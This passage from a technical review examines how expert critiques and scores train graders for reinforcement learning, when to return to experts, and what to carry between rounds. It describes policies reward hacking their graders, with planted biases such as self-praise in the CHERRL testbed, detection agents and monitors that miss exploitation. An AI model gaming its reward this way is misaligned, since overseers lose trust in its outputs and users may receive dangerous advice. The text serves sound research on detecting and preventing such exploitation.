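They advise other developers to start with 50 to 100 scored answers that cover the whole range of quality. If all the answers come from a strong model, the grader gets few bad examples and learns little about recognising them. This matters more in training, where the policy may produce kinds of bad answer that no earlier model wrote.

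### Scores and critiques under training

Ye and Benton tested graders under training on their short-story task, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the expert. Their scores-only grader was Qwen3-8B with an added output layer that predicts the expert's score directly. They trained it on as many stories as the heavy-budget grader.

In every round, the policy over-optimised against the scores-only grader within 200 steps. Each update with fresh scores sharply raised the correlation between the grader's advantages and the expert's on the policy's current stories, but the correlation collapsed again as the policy changed. A high correlation right after an update therefore did not mean that the scores-only grader would stay reliable. The grader that learned from full critiques was much more robust, and its rounds lasted 800 steps.

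Worked examples in the prompt had a similar weakness. Ye and Benton found sets of five graded stories that gave the grader a high initial correlation with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against these graders sooner than against graders with a rubric. Correlation with the expert is a good way to choose between rubrics, but a higher correlation is not a good reason to use a set of examples instead of a rubric.

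A plausible explanation is that a score doesn't show why an answer is good or bad. Suppose a physician gives 20 to an answer that recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, and 85 to one that advises against it. The grader could fit both scores by rewarding caution, a mention of the pharmacist, or the second answer's length. Any of these might predict the physician's scores well until a policy learns to write long, cautious answers that mention a pharmacist and still recommend ibuprofen. If the physician also writes that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, that single critique rules out most of these other reasons for the scores.

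The experiment doesn't establish this, because the graders also differed in how they reached a score. The scores-only grader gave a number straight after reading the story, while the other wrote an assessment first. Writing out its reasoning might make a grader more robust regardless of what it learned from. A fairer test would use a grader that writes an assessment but learns only from the expert's scores. PrecepTron is close to that design, since it gives a justification with each score, but nobody appears to have trained a policy against it.

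Writing a rubric takes few expert assessments. In Ye and Benton's loop, each rubric drew on ten assessed stories. But the rubrics varied in quality, with correlations that differed by around 0.1, so Ye and Benton generated 20 at a time and used 800 expert-scored stories to find the best three. They then averaged the scores from those three. This form of the loop used most of its expert samples to choose graders and check for over-optimisation, rather than to teach. At ten minutes each, 800 assessments would take a physician 133 hours. A developer short of expert time might reasonably accept the first sensible rubric.

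Results also depended on whether the guidance was general or specific to a topic. On stories, giving the grader two expert-assessed examples per topic recovered about 35% of the possible improvement with about 5,000 expert samples, while a separate rubric for each topic recovered almost none. Neither method helped on research plans.

### Critiques in the grader's own words

In the story experiments, a small first batch of critiques made the grader worse, perhaps because it learned the expert's style before the expert's judgement. This may be partly because so little of the training concerns the score. If an assessment is 500 tokens long and the score takes up two, over 99% of the tokens the grader trains on are the expert's commentary.

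This may also explain why 93 scored answers were enough to improve PrecepTron on the landmark cases. It was trained to predict the physicians' score, and LoRA limited how far its parameters could move, whereas Ye and Benton adjusted every parameter of a model a quarter of the size. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one measures agreement over all answers and the other correlation within each prompt. Still, a developer with a hundred physician scores has a method that works on fixed answers, which may not be true for a developer with a hundred critiques.

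Ye and Benton also tried context distillation, which lets the grader learn from a critique without copying its wording. A model often behaves better when its prompt contains helpful information, and context distillation trains it to behave that way without the information. For a grader, this takes four steps.

1. The expert critiques an answer.
2. The grader reads the answer with the critique in its prompt, and writes its own assessment and score.
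3. The developer discards any assessment that mentions the critique.
4. The grader trains to produce the remaining assessments from the answer alone.

In the warfarin example, the physician might write, "dangerous with warfarin, whatever the dose." Given this note, the grader would write in its usual style that the drugs interact and give the answer a low score. It would then learn to write the same assessment without the note.

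On stories, context distillation recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as copying the expert's assessments did. It used the ultra-light budget's 3,000 opening samples and smaller updates. The two methods also involved similar amounts of training, since three passes through up to three assessments per story is about as much as nine passes through the copied ones. Ye and Benton expected context distillation to reduce the mismatch in style, but they don't report whether it would work with fewer than 3,000 critiques.

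The grader also learned just as much when the expert supplied a critique without a score. This could simplify work with physicians, who may mean different things by 70 out of 100 even when they agree about what is wrong with an answer. But the stand-in for the expert was told to cite specific details and cover strengths and weaknesses thoroughly, so a reader could probably guess most of its scores from its critiques. A physician's hurried note may not show whether a fault is trivial or disqualifying.

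### Stretching a small set of critiques

Preference labels, which record only which of two answers someone chose, are much easier to collect than critiques. *EnGRICH* uses 12,000 pairs of answers with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. Its grader reads a question and two answers, writes a critique of both, and picks one. Rewarding the grader only for correct picks gives a weak signal, because a random pick is right half the time and a correct pick can rest on a bad argument.

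To judge the arguments as well, the researchers had a language model turn each human critique into a short list of points that a good critique of that pair should make. They then trained a second model, the rubric generator, to write such lists from the question and the answers alone, so that it could also supply them for pairs that nobody had critiqued. A third model, the verifier, compares the grader's critique with the list. If the critique gets $m$ points right, leaves out or only partly covers $u$, and misstates $e$, its score is

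$$\text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique with three points right, one missing and one misstated has a Keypoint-F1 of 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. Leaving out the misstated point would raise it to 6/8, or 0.75, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. The grader receives 1 plus half its Keypoint-F1 for a correct pick, or 1.33 in this example, and nothing for a wrong pick, however good the critique.

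The rubric generator keeps learning while the grader trains. On pairs with human critiques, it is rewarded when its points rank the grader's critiques in the same order as the points from the human critique. On other pairs, its points should rank critiques that led to correct picks above those that led to wrong ones. When all eight of the grader's attempts at a pair are wrong, the grader would otherwise learn nothing from them, so it revises one attempt using the verifier's findings, without seeing the right answer.

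| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained grader | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the 12,000 human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewarding correct picks only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Full method | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation made the smaller model slightly worse, even with 12,000 human-written critiques. This resembles the early decline in the story experiments.

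Removing parts of the method from the larger grader shows where its gain came from. Applying the critique-based training only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, and rewarding correct picks on the rest, gave an average of 67.4, no better than rewarding correct picks throughout. Freezing the rubric generator after its initial training on human critiques gave 66.7. The critiques therefore helped only when the method extended them to other pairs and used the preference labels to keep improving the rubric points. They did add something beyond the preference labels, since accuracy rose as the number of critiqued pairs increased from none to 12,000 while the 60,000 preference labels stayed the same.

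The method also made the grader's reasons more reliable. With the full method, GPT-5.5 judged that 17% of the larger grader's correct picks came with a critique that largely missed the main arguments in the human critique. Without the reward for good critiques, the figure was 26%. A grader that is right for the wrong reasons should be easier to exploit once the policy's answers change, but these figures come from a fixed set of answers, so they don't measure that effect.

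The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each of several graders for only 100 steps. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-5.5 judged answers to difficult prompts, the policy's score rose from 15.2 to 21.4 with the *EnGRICH* grader and to 19.2 with the grader that learned only from preferences. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, the policy improved from 84.8 to 87.1 with the *EnGRICH* grader. Its IFEval score fell by about a point or less with the preference-only grader and two other alternatives. Such a small drop could be noise or an early sign of over-optimisation.

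The scores-only grader in the story experiments lasted for up to 200 steps, so lasting 100 is little evidence of robustness. The researchers also didn't track whether the grader's scores diverged from a trusted judge's during training. The result supports using human critiques to build a better starting grader, but it doesn't show how long that grader would remain useful.

### Critiques without a grader

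A developer can also use critiques to change the policy directly. Ye and Benton used the stand-in expert's critiques to rewrite the policy's instructions. With budgets from hundreds to thousands of expert labels, this achieved none of the possible gain on stories and 25% of it on research plans, less than training against the original grader without any critiques.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, instead changed the policy's parameters, using critiques from a model weaker than the policy. The policy writes an answer, the weaker model critiques it, and the policy revises its answer. If the revision is correct and the critique is relevant, they train the policy to predict the tokens of its original answer as it would if the critique were in its prompt. This is context distillation again, applied to the policy rather than the grader.

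Before training anything, Jin and colleagues tested whether critiques improved revisions. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model 16 attempts at each IFEval prompt. It produced at least one correct answer 77.8% of the time without revision, and 90.8% of the time when it revised each answer using a critique from a model about a quarter of its size. The figure was still 88.0% when they reused a critique chosen, where possible, for having turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They never had the model revise without a critique, so much of the gain may come from having a second try.

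Training raised the policy's average IFEval score from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 difficult science questions, a smaller policy improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the training data, but by the tenth pass its score had fallen to 39.3%.

The method depends on knowing whether the revised answer is correct, which a computer can check for multiple-choice questions and explicit instructions. For the warfarin question, a physician would have to judge the revision as well as critique the original. The method also needs many critiques, because each one trains the policy on a single answer. The instruction-following experiment used 2,500 prompts with eight answers each, or 20,000 critiques per pass. A physician who spent ten minutes on each critique would need over 3,300 hours to write them all.

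## Deciding when to return to the experts, and with which outputs

A grader's average score rises during training whether or not the policy is improving, so a developer needs another way to tell when training has stopped helping. The most direct way is to have an expert score a sample of the policy's current answers. Other signals take less expert time or none, but can miss failures that an expert would catch.

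### Scoring a sample every 50 steps

Ye and Benton checked the policy's outputs regularly in the version of the loop that rewrites the grader's instructions, again with a stronger AI model as the expert. After every 50 training steps, this stand-in expert scored 100 outputs. If the average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, they stopped and updated the grader. They wanted to catch over-optimisation early because they found it difficult to reverse.

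Their paper doesn't specify which standard deviation the rule uses, and the choice matters a lot. Suppose the scores of individual stories have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 100 scores then has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$ point, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$$

If the rule means the spread of individual scores, training stops only after a fall of 10 points between checks, so a policy that lost one point every 50 steps would almost never trigger a stop. If the rule means the standard error of the difference, training stops after a measured fall of 1.4 points. That would catch a real fall of 3 points 87% of the time, but it would also stop training at 16% of the checks where nothing had changed.

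Real changes between checks are often smaller than this noise. Direct training on expert scores raised the story score by 39 points over roughly 2,300 steps, or about 0.8 points per 50 steps. To detect a one-point fall with 80% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer would need about 1,240 expert scores at each check. At ten minutes each, those scores would take more than 200 hours, compared with 17 hours for 100 scores.

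A developer can measure change more precisely with the same 100 scores by using the same prompts at every check. Some topics lead to better stories than others, so when the prompts change, part of the difference between two checks comes from the topics. If topics account for half of the variance, repeating them lowers the standard error of the difference from 1.4 points to 1. Ye and Benton chose prompts for their checks at random by default.

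Looking at several checks together also helps. Six consecutive checks, each with a standard error of 1 point, determine a steady trend to within about 0.24 points per 50 steps, which is precise enough to clearly detect a decline of 0.8 points per 50 steps. But collecting six checks takes 250 steps, and some policies over-optimised sooner.

Scoring more answers is usually better for a check than scoring each answer twice. When Ye and Benton's stand-in scored the same story repeatedly, its scores varied by 4 to 5 points, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in this example. Scoring 100 stories twice would lower the standard error of the average from 1 to 0.95, while scoring 200 stories once would lower it to 0.71. Physicians may disagree with each other more than the stand-in's scores varied, which would make second opinions more valuable.

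The advantage correlation measures whether the grader and the expert rank answers to the same prompt alike. It gives some warning of what the next training steps will do, whereas an average expert score describes what training has already done. Measuring it requires several answers to each prompt, so a check that takes one answer from each of 100 prompts can't provide it. Ye and Benton chose between rubrics using 800 stories, 16 for each of 50 prompts, which is close to the thousand or so needed for a clean measurement.

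A smaller sample would be hard to interpret. If the true correlation averages 0.5 but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.05 with 800 scores and about 0.15 with roughly 100 scores from six prompts. An error of 0.15 is larger than the typical difference of 0.1 between two of Ye and Benton's rubrics. Even a precisely measured correlation can't replace checking the expert scores themselves, since those scores sometimes fell while the correlation was positive.

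### Updating on a fixed schedule

Ye and Benton used no such checks for the more robust graders they trained on critiques. They updated these graders at fixed intervals, and the exact interval had little effect on the results as long as it was reasonable.

A fixed schedule saves a lot of expert time because it doesn't need regular checks to decide when to update. Checking 100 stories every 50 steps would take 1,000 expert scores over a 500-step round, two-thirds of the 1,500 needed for the ultra-light update at the end of the round. A schedule would also suit physicians, who could reserve time in advance instead of waiting for a warning.

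If the expert gives scores as well as critiques, each update also gives the developer a precise check without further expert work. With 1,500 scores, the standard error of the average is about 0.26 points. The average shows whether the round as a whole improved the policy, but not whether the policy peaked halfway through and then declined.

The interval is hard to choose. A schedule of 500 steps would have been much too long for the scores-only grader, which never lasted more than 200. Ye and Benton also found that expert scores could start to fall at very different points in different runs. A developer who plans to use human experts could first run the training with a stronger model in their place, then choose an interval well below the shortest time to over-optimisation. That would be only a rough guide, because the grader may fail sooner on faults that the physicians can see but the stronger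 model misses.

### Combining a few expert scores with many grader scores

An unreliable grader can still make an expert check more precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for combining a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of model predictions. Its examples come from fields such as astronomy and the study of proteins, but the method fits this problem well.

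Suppose the policy writes 3,100 answers. The grader scores all of them, and the expert scores a random 100. If $f$ is the grader's score and $Y$ the expert's, the estimate of the average expert score is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

Here $\tilde X_i$ are the $N = 3{,}000$ answers that only the grader scored, and $X_i$ are the $n = 100$ that both the grader and the experts scored. The first term is the grader's average. The second, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues call the rectifier, measures how much the grader overrates answers.

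For example, say the grader's average is 68 for the 3,000 answers and 70 for the other 100, while the expert's average for those 100 is 62. The grader overrates those 100 by 8 points on average, so the estimate is 68 − 8 = 60. This is lower than the 62 from the expert scores alone because, judging by the grader's scores, the 100 answers the expert happened to get were slightly better than usual.

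The estimate is unbiased even if the grader is badly wrong, because the expert scores correct for its average error. But a bad grader can make it less precise than the expert scores alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the grader's information a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Bars denote averages over the sets of $n$ and $N$ answers. A weight of 0 removes the grader from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, a weight of 0.7 gives 62 + 0.7 × (68 − 70) = 60.6.

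The best weight follows from the variance of this estimate. When grader scores are so plentiful that their average is effectively exact, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda r\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the expert's and grader's scores, and $r$ is their correlation. This is smallest at $\lambda = r\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, where it equals

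$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1-r^2)$$

Adding the grader's scores to an expert-only check therefore multiplies the check's variance by $1 - r^2$. The table shows the effect when both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 10.

| Correlation between grader and expert scores | Variance with weight 1, relative to expert scores alone | Variance with the best weight | Standard error with 100 expert scores | Expert scores needed to match 100 without the grader |
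|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 91 |

At a correlation of 0.7, a physician could score 51 answers instead of 100, which saves about eight hours per check at ten minutes per answer. At 0.3, the saving is only an hour and a half. If the correlation falls towards zero as the policy exploits the grader, the method saves the least time when the developer most needs a precise check. A strongly negative correlation would also save time if the formula allowed a negative weight, as the one in *PPI++* does. The version in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) does not.

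This calculation uses the correlation across all answers, whereas the advantage correlation is measured within each prompt. A grader that predicts which prompts are hard can therefore make the average more precise even if it ranks the answers to each prompt backwards. However, if the developer uses the same prompts at every check, differences between prompts no longer add noise, and the grader helps only to the extent that it predicts differences between answers to the same prompt.

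The method also works for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an answer contains dangerous advice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for this case. Suppose 10% of answers are dangerous, and the grader flags 80% of those and 10% of the safe ones. With 100 physician verdicts alone, the estimated share of dangerous answers has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. Adding plentiful grader verdicts lowers this to 2.5. If the policy learns to write dangerous answers that the grader flags only 30% of the time, the standard error rises to about 2.9, and the grader hardly helps.

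The original method assumes that the expert-scored answers come from the same distribution as the others. A developer therefore can't use last month's expert scores to correct the grader's scores for this month's policy, and every check needs some fresh expert scores.

The grader's predictions must also be independent of the expert scores used to correct them, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. A grader trained on a set of critiques will probably make smaller errors on those answers than on others, so the correction would be too small. New expert scores should therefore be used to check the grader before they are used to train it. When the same few labels are needed for both training and correction, Zrnic and Candès (2023) offer a variant in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* that they found consistently more powerful than setting some of the labels aside for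 training.

### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap compares how the policy answers a question with and without access to the rubric. This signal requires neither an expert nor a panel of stronger models.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in the prompt ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$).
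3. Calculate the same quantity for the same answer without the rubric ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$).
4. Average the difference over all the answers:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of answers per question, and $o_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to question $i$. The gap is normally negative because the answers are more likely under the prompt that produced them. For example, an average log-probability of −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it gives a gap of −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

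If the policy learns to mention the risk of bleeding, as the warfarin rubric requires, the gap should shrink. If it instead learns vague wording that the grader wrongly counts as a warning, its usual answers may move away from those it writes when asked to meet the criteria, and the gap may widen again. This is a plausible reason for the gap to follow real progress on the rubric, though the experiments don't test the mechanism directly.

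In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the gap correlated strongly (0.91 to 0.97) with the score from the panel of stronger models. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because two curves that both rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly anyway. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With the weak grader, the gap stopped improving midway through training.

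Mahmoud and colleagues also checked whether the answers written with the rubric were getting worse, since that could close the gap even if the policy hadn't improved. The panel's scores for these answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Even the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the highest score it reached without the rubric when trained with the weak grader.

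However, the choice of when to stop made little difference in these runs. In the medical runs with the weak grader and three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while stopping at the grader's peak, near the end of training, lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap would be a more useful stopping signal if expert scores fell sharply after their peak, as they did in some of the story runs, but these results don't show how well it would work in that case.

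The gap can't reveal a criterion that the rubric omits, because it compares the policy's answers with those the same policy gives when it sees the rubric. If the rubric doesn't mention blood thinners, the policy may recommend ibuprofen to a patient who takes them, whether or not the rubric is in its prompt. As the two sets of answers become more alike, the gap moves towards zero, and the developer gets no warning. Something like this happened with the strong grader in medicine, where the gap kept improving until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on most questions.

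It also requires a rubric to put in the prompt. A grader trained on thousands of critiques doesn't have one, so a developer would first have to write down what the grader had learned.

### Looking for exploitation in the training logs

A developer can also have an AI agent read the policy's outputs and look for suspicious changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this on runs with known grader biases, using a testbed called CHERRL. A language model scores each answer against a rubric, and a second one adds a bonus if the answer has a feature that the experimenters chose:

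$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the combined score, while the experimenters follow the two parts separately.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on two tasks, answering health questions and following instructions. Each of the eight runs combined one task with one of four planted preferences: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed structure. The model exploited the preference in six runs. In the run with self-praise on health questions, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the self-praise bonus raised it to 47.4.

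The researchers placed the start of exploitation at the step where the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the planted feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, usually sooner if the feature had been more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. If a grader over-rewards disclaimers, a policy might therefore exploit this quite early, because good medical answers often contain them. The late cases matter for scheduling expert checks because 400 steps without exploitation didn't mean the grader was safe.

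The detection agent, RHDA, gets the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, hypothesizes what has changed, measures the change with its own code, and narrows down when it began. The table shows the estimates from the more accurate of two versions.

| Planted preference and task | Start of exploitation (range over thresholds) | Agent's estimate |
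|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Particular words, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Fixed structure, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The agent missed by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the run with a fixed structure, where exploitation developed gradually. A general coding agent built on the same language model missed by 33. Simpler monitors, which judged samples from 16 points in training one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Seeing the scores didn't help them. Many of these changes are obvious only when samples are compared. A single answer containing "empower" looks normal, but the policy that learned to exploit the preference for this word used it over and over.

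The agent reconstructed what happened well, but these results don't show that it would have raised an alarm in time. It read the complete log, including late answers in which the habit was obvious. An agent monitoring training at step 130 would not have those later answers for comparison. The comparison also covers only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

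The planted preferences are also easy to recognise once someone points them out. To notice that a policy has gradually stopped asking which other medicines a person takes, the agent would have to know that the question matters. An agent like this could help decide when to ask for an early expert check, but the absence of reported problems is not a reason to skip one.

### Which outputs to send

Choosing outputs that the grader finds difficult seems like an obvious way to save expert time. Ye and Benton tested this on the short-story task when they rewrote the grader's instructions, choosing from a pool of about 100 outputs in three ways:

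- at random;
- by how much ten scores from the same grader varied, relative to their average;
- by how far the grader's advantage for an output was from the expert's.

The method of selecting outputs made no difference to how well the new grader agreed with the expert, either before training or after 350 steps. Two sets of instructions based on the same outputs differed more from each other than the selection methods did on average.

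This may be partly because the instructions used only five to ten examples. If clichés and heavy-handed endings are common, almost any ten stories will contain some, and the model that writes the rubric will detect them. Rubrics written from the same examples also vary so much that only a large improvement from the selection method would be visible.

Variation between the grader's scores is also a poor guide to its worst mistakes. A grader that consistently misses a drug interaction may give a dangerous answer ten high scores, with little variation between them. Choosing outputs by how much the grader disagrees with the expert would find that answer, but the expert would first have to score the whole pool, so this method saves space in the grader's prompt but no expert time.

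Choosing outputs has helped when the options differed more. Bai and colleagues got a better policy from the same number of comparisons when some of the comparisons included replies from improved policies. They were choosing between sources of replies, whereas Ye and Benton chose among outputs from a single version of the policy. The loop already gets the benefit of newer sources by collecting critiques of the latest outputs. Picking particular outputs from that batch may add little, at least for writing a rubric. Similarly, in 2017 Christiano and colleagues asked people about the clips on which several graders disagreed most, and found that this made results worse on some tasks.

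Ye and Benton did not test selecting which stories the expert critiques for the grader's training. Selection could matter more there because there is much more to choose from. In a 500-step round of the ultra-light budget, the policy writes 32,000 stories and the expert reads 1,500 for the update.

Selecting which outputs experts review should help most with rare, serious errors. Suppose one answer in a hundred is dangerous. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. If a separate screening model flags 80% of dangerous answers and 10% of safe ones, about 7.5% of the flagged answers are dangerous, so a sample of 100 flagged answers would contain seven or eight dangerous ones on average. The screening model would still miss a fifth of the dangerous answers, and those could be the ones the policy is learning to write.

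Flagged answers also can't be used to check the policy's average score, because they are worse than its usual answers. A physician with time for 100 answers could read 70 chosen at random and 30 flagged by the screening model, and use only the 70 for the check. Compared with reading 100 random answers, this would raise the standard error of the difference between two checks from 1.4 to 1.7 points, but the physician would see about three dangerous answers instead of one.

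## What to carry from one round to the next

After each new batch of expert judgements, the developer chooses which judgements to train the grader on, which graders to use for scoring, and which version of the policy to train next. These choices require computing time but no expert time.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared options for all three. They used AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot, and a policy with 410 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the expert. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the stand-in picked the better one. A new grader with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from these picks, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps, with a very weak penalty for moving away from its starting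 point. The team ran one configuration with four random seeds and the rest with eight.

These models are tiny by today's standards. Even Qwen3-8B, the small model that wrote the short stories in Ye and Benton's experiments, has about 20 times as many parameters as this policy and over 100 times as many as the smaller grader. So the results are better evidence about which choices matter than about how much they matter.

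### Reading a KL-reward curve

Wolf and colleagues report most of their results as KL-reward curves. Every 300 steps, they measured the policy's average expert score and its KL divergence from the original policy, then plotted the score against the divergence. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a better grader gives a higher curve that turns down later. Using KL divergence instead of training steps makes it easier to compare runs in which the policy changes at different speeds.

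The policies in this experiment moved far from the original policy. At a divergence of 200, an answer's log-probability is on average 200 lower under the original policy than under the trained one. Answers had at most 256 tokens, so the average drop is at least 0.78 per token, which means the original policy typically gives each token less than half the probability that the trained policy does.

In the first round, expert scores fell sharply, to below zero, once divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the original model in each round, the round-four scores stayed positive even at large divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth regardless of what the team carried forward.

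More rounds might not remove the rest. The loop would settle if retraining the grader on the optimised policy's answers produced the same grader. Repeated retraining provably reaches such a point under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the grader causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

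### Old judgements and new ones

The team compared three sets of training data for the newest grader: the latest 1,000 judgements, all judgements so far, and a sample of 1,000 spread equally over the rounds. Each time, they restarted the policy from the original model and scored its answers with that grader only.

Keeping everything gave the highest expert scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. The mixed sample did slightly better than the latest batch alone.

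Much of the advantage of keeping every judgement may come from having more data, since by round four the grader that kept them all had 4,000 and the others had 1,000. Extra data would be unusually valuable at this scale, because graders with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When the total stayed at 1,000, replacing three-quarters of the newest judgements with older ones made little difference. Old judgements are therefore worth keeping mainly as extra data that the developer has already paid for. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also found that policies did better when the grader trained on a mixture of early and newer comparisons than on either alone.

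Reusing old critiques takes little extra compute. Under Ye and Benton's ultra-light budget for stories, the expert writes 7,500 critiques over four rounds. Training a new grader each round on all the critiques so far would mean processing 21,000 critiques per pass instead of 7,500. That is still little work compared with scoring the 128,000 stories the policy writes.

Training only on the latest answers may also be risky. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's answers determine what the grader learns from next. They describe "alignment collapse", a cycle in which the policy exploits the grader's blind spots and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the same errors. In their experiments with small neural networks, this was particularly likely when the grader lacked the capacity to represent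 the true reward.

Their analysis treats each answer as having two effects, one on the current score and one on the next grader. A training method that took both into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\ I(x,y)\rangle$$

$r(x,y)$ is the grader's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $I(x,y)$ is how the grader's parameters would change if that answer counted slightly more in the grader's training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the grader's average score for the policy's answers. The last term, which ordinary training omits, is typically negative when the grader overrates an answer and the expert's judgement would correct this. It then reduces the policy's incentive to give that answer.

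Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of it as a penalty. This prevented collapse in controlled experiments and in training a billion-parameter language model. They assume in their equations that the grader trains only on the current policy's answers, so keeping older judgements should weaken the cycle.

### One grader or several

A developer can also keep the graders from earlier rounds and combine them. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the graders' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their parameters to make a single grader.

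Averaging scores can bring back a mistake that the newest grader has stopped making. Suppose the graders from four rounds score two answers to the warfarin question as follows.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends ibuprofen | 90 | 85 | 80 | 40 | 73.75 | 40 |
| Advises against ibuprofen | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 71.25 | 70 |

The newest grader scores the safe answer much higher, but the average score is slightly higher for the dangerous one. Taking the lowest score avoids this problem, but one old grader can then keep a good answer's score low indefinitely.

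With the 70-million-parameter graders, averaging scores did not significantly improve on using the newest grader alone, and averaging parameters made little difference except at medium distances. With the 160-million-parameter graders, taking the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both methods nearly matched a single grader trained on all the data. The single grader is still simpler, because combining scores requires running every old grader on every answer. On this evidence, a developer who has kept the old judgements has little reason to keep the old graders.

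Combining graders also doesn't help with mistakes they share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems, using several models' judgements of its solutions as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had apparently learned to write in ways that all the judges scored highly.

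### Where the policy restarts

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the safest starting point was the original policy. When they continued with the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average expert score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. A policy that restarted from the original, with graders trained on the same kind of mixed sample, improved in every round.

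They attribute the failure to recover to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. If every answer the policy writes to the warfarin question recommends ibuprofen, even a perfect grader has no safe answer to reward. New expert judgements would also be less informative, because the expert would be comparing nearly identical answers.

As a compromise, the team tried starting each round from a point between the previous round's starting and final policies:

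$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{end}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\eta$ sets how much of the last round's change to keep. Policies trained this way improved steadily, and more so with the larger grader, but after four rounds they still hadn't caught up with those that restarted from the original model. The method also couldn't rescue the runs with the worst over-optimisation.

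The test put policies that continued from one round to the next at a disadvantage, because every round lasted 6,000 steps even if expert scores had peaked much earlier. Ye and Benton also usually continued training the same policy, and their policies did well with graders trained on critiques. Continuing therefore seems reasonable if the developer stops each round before expert scores decline. If training runs past that point, the developer could return to the last version saved before the decline.

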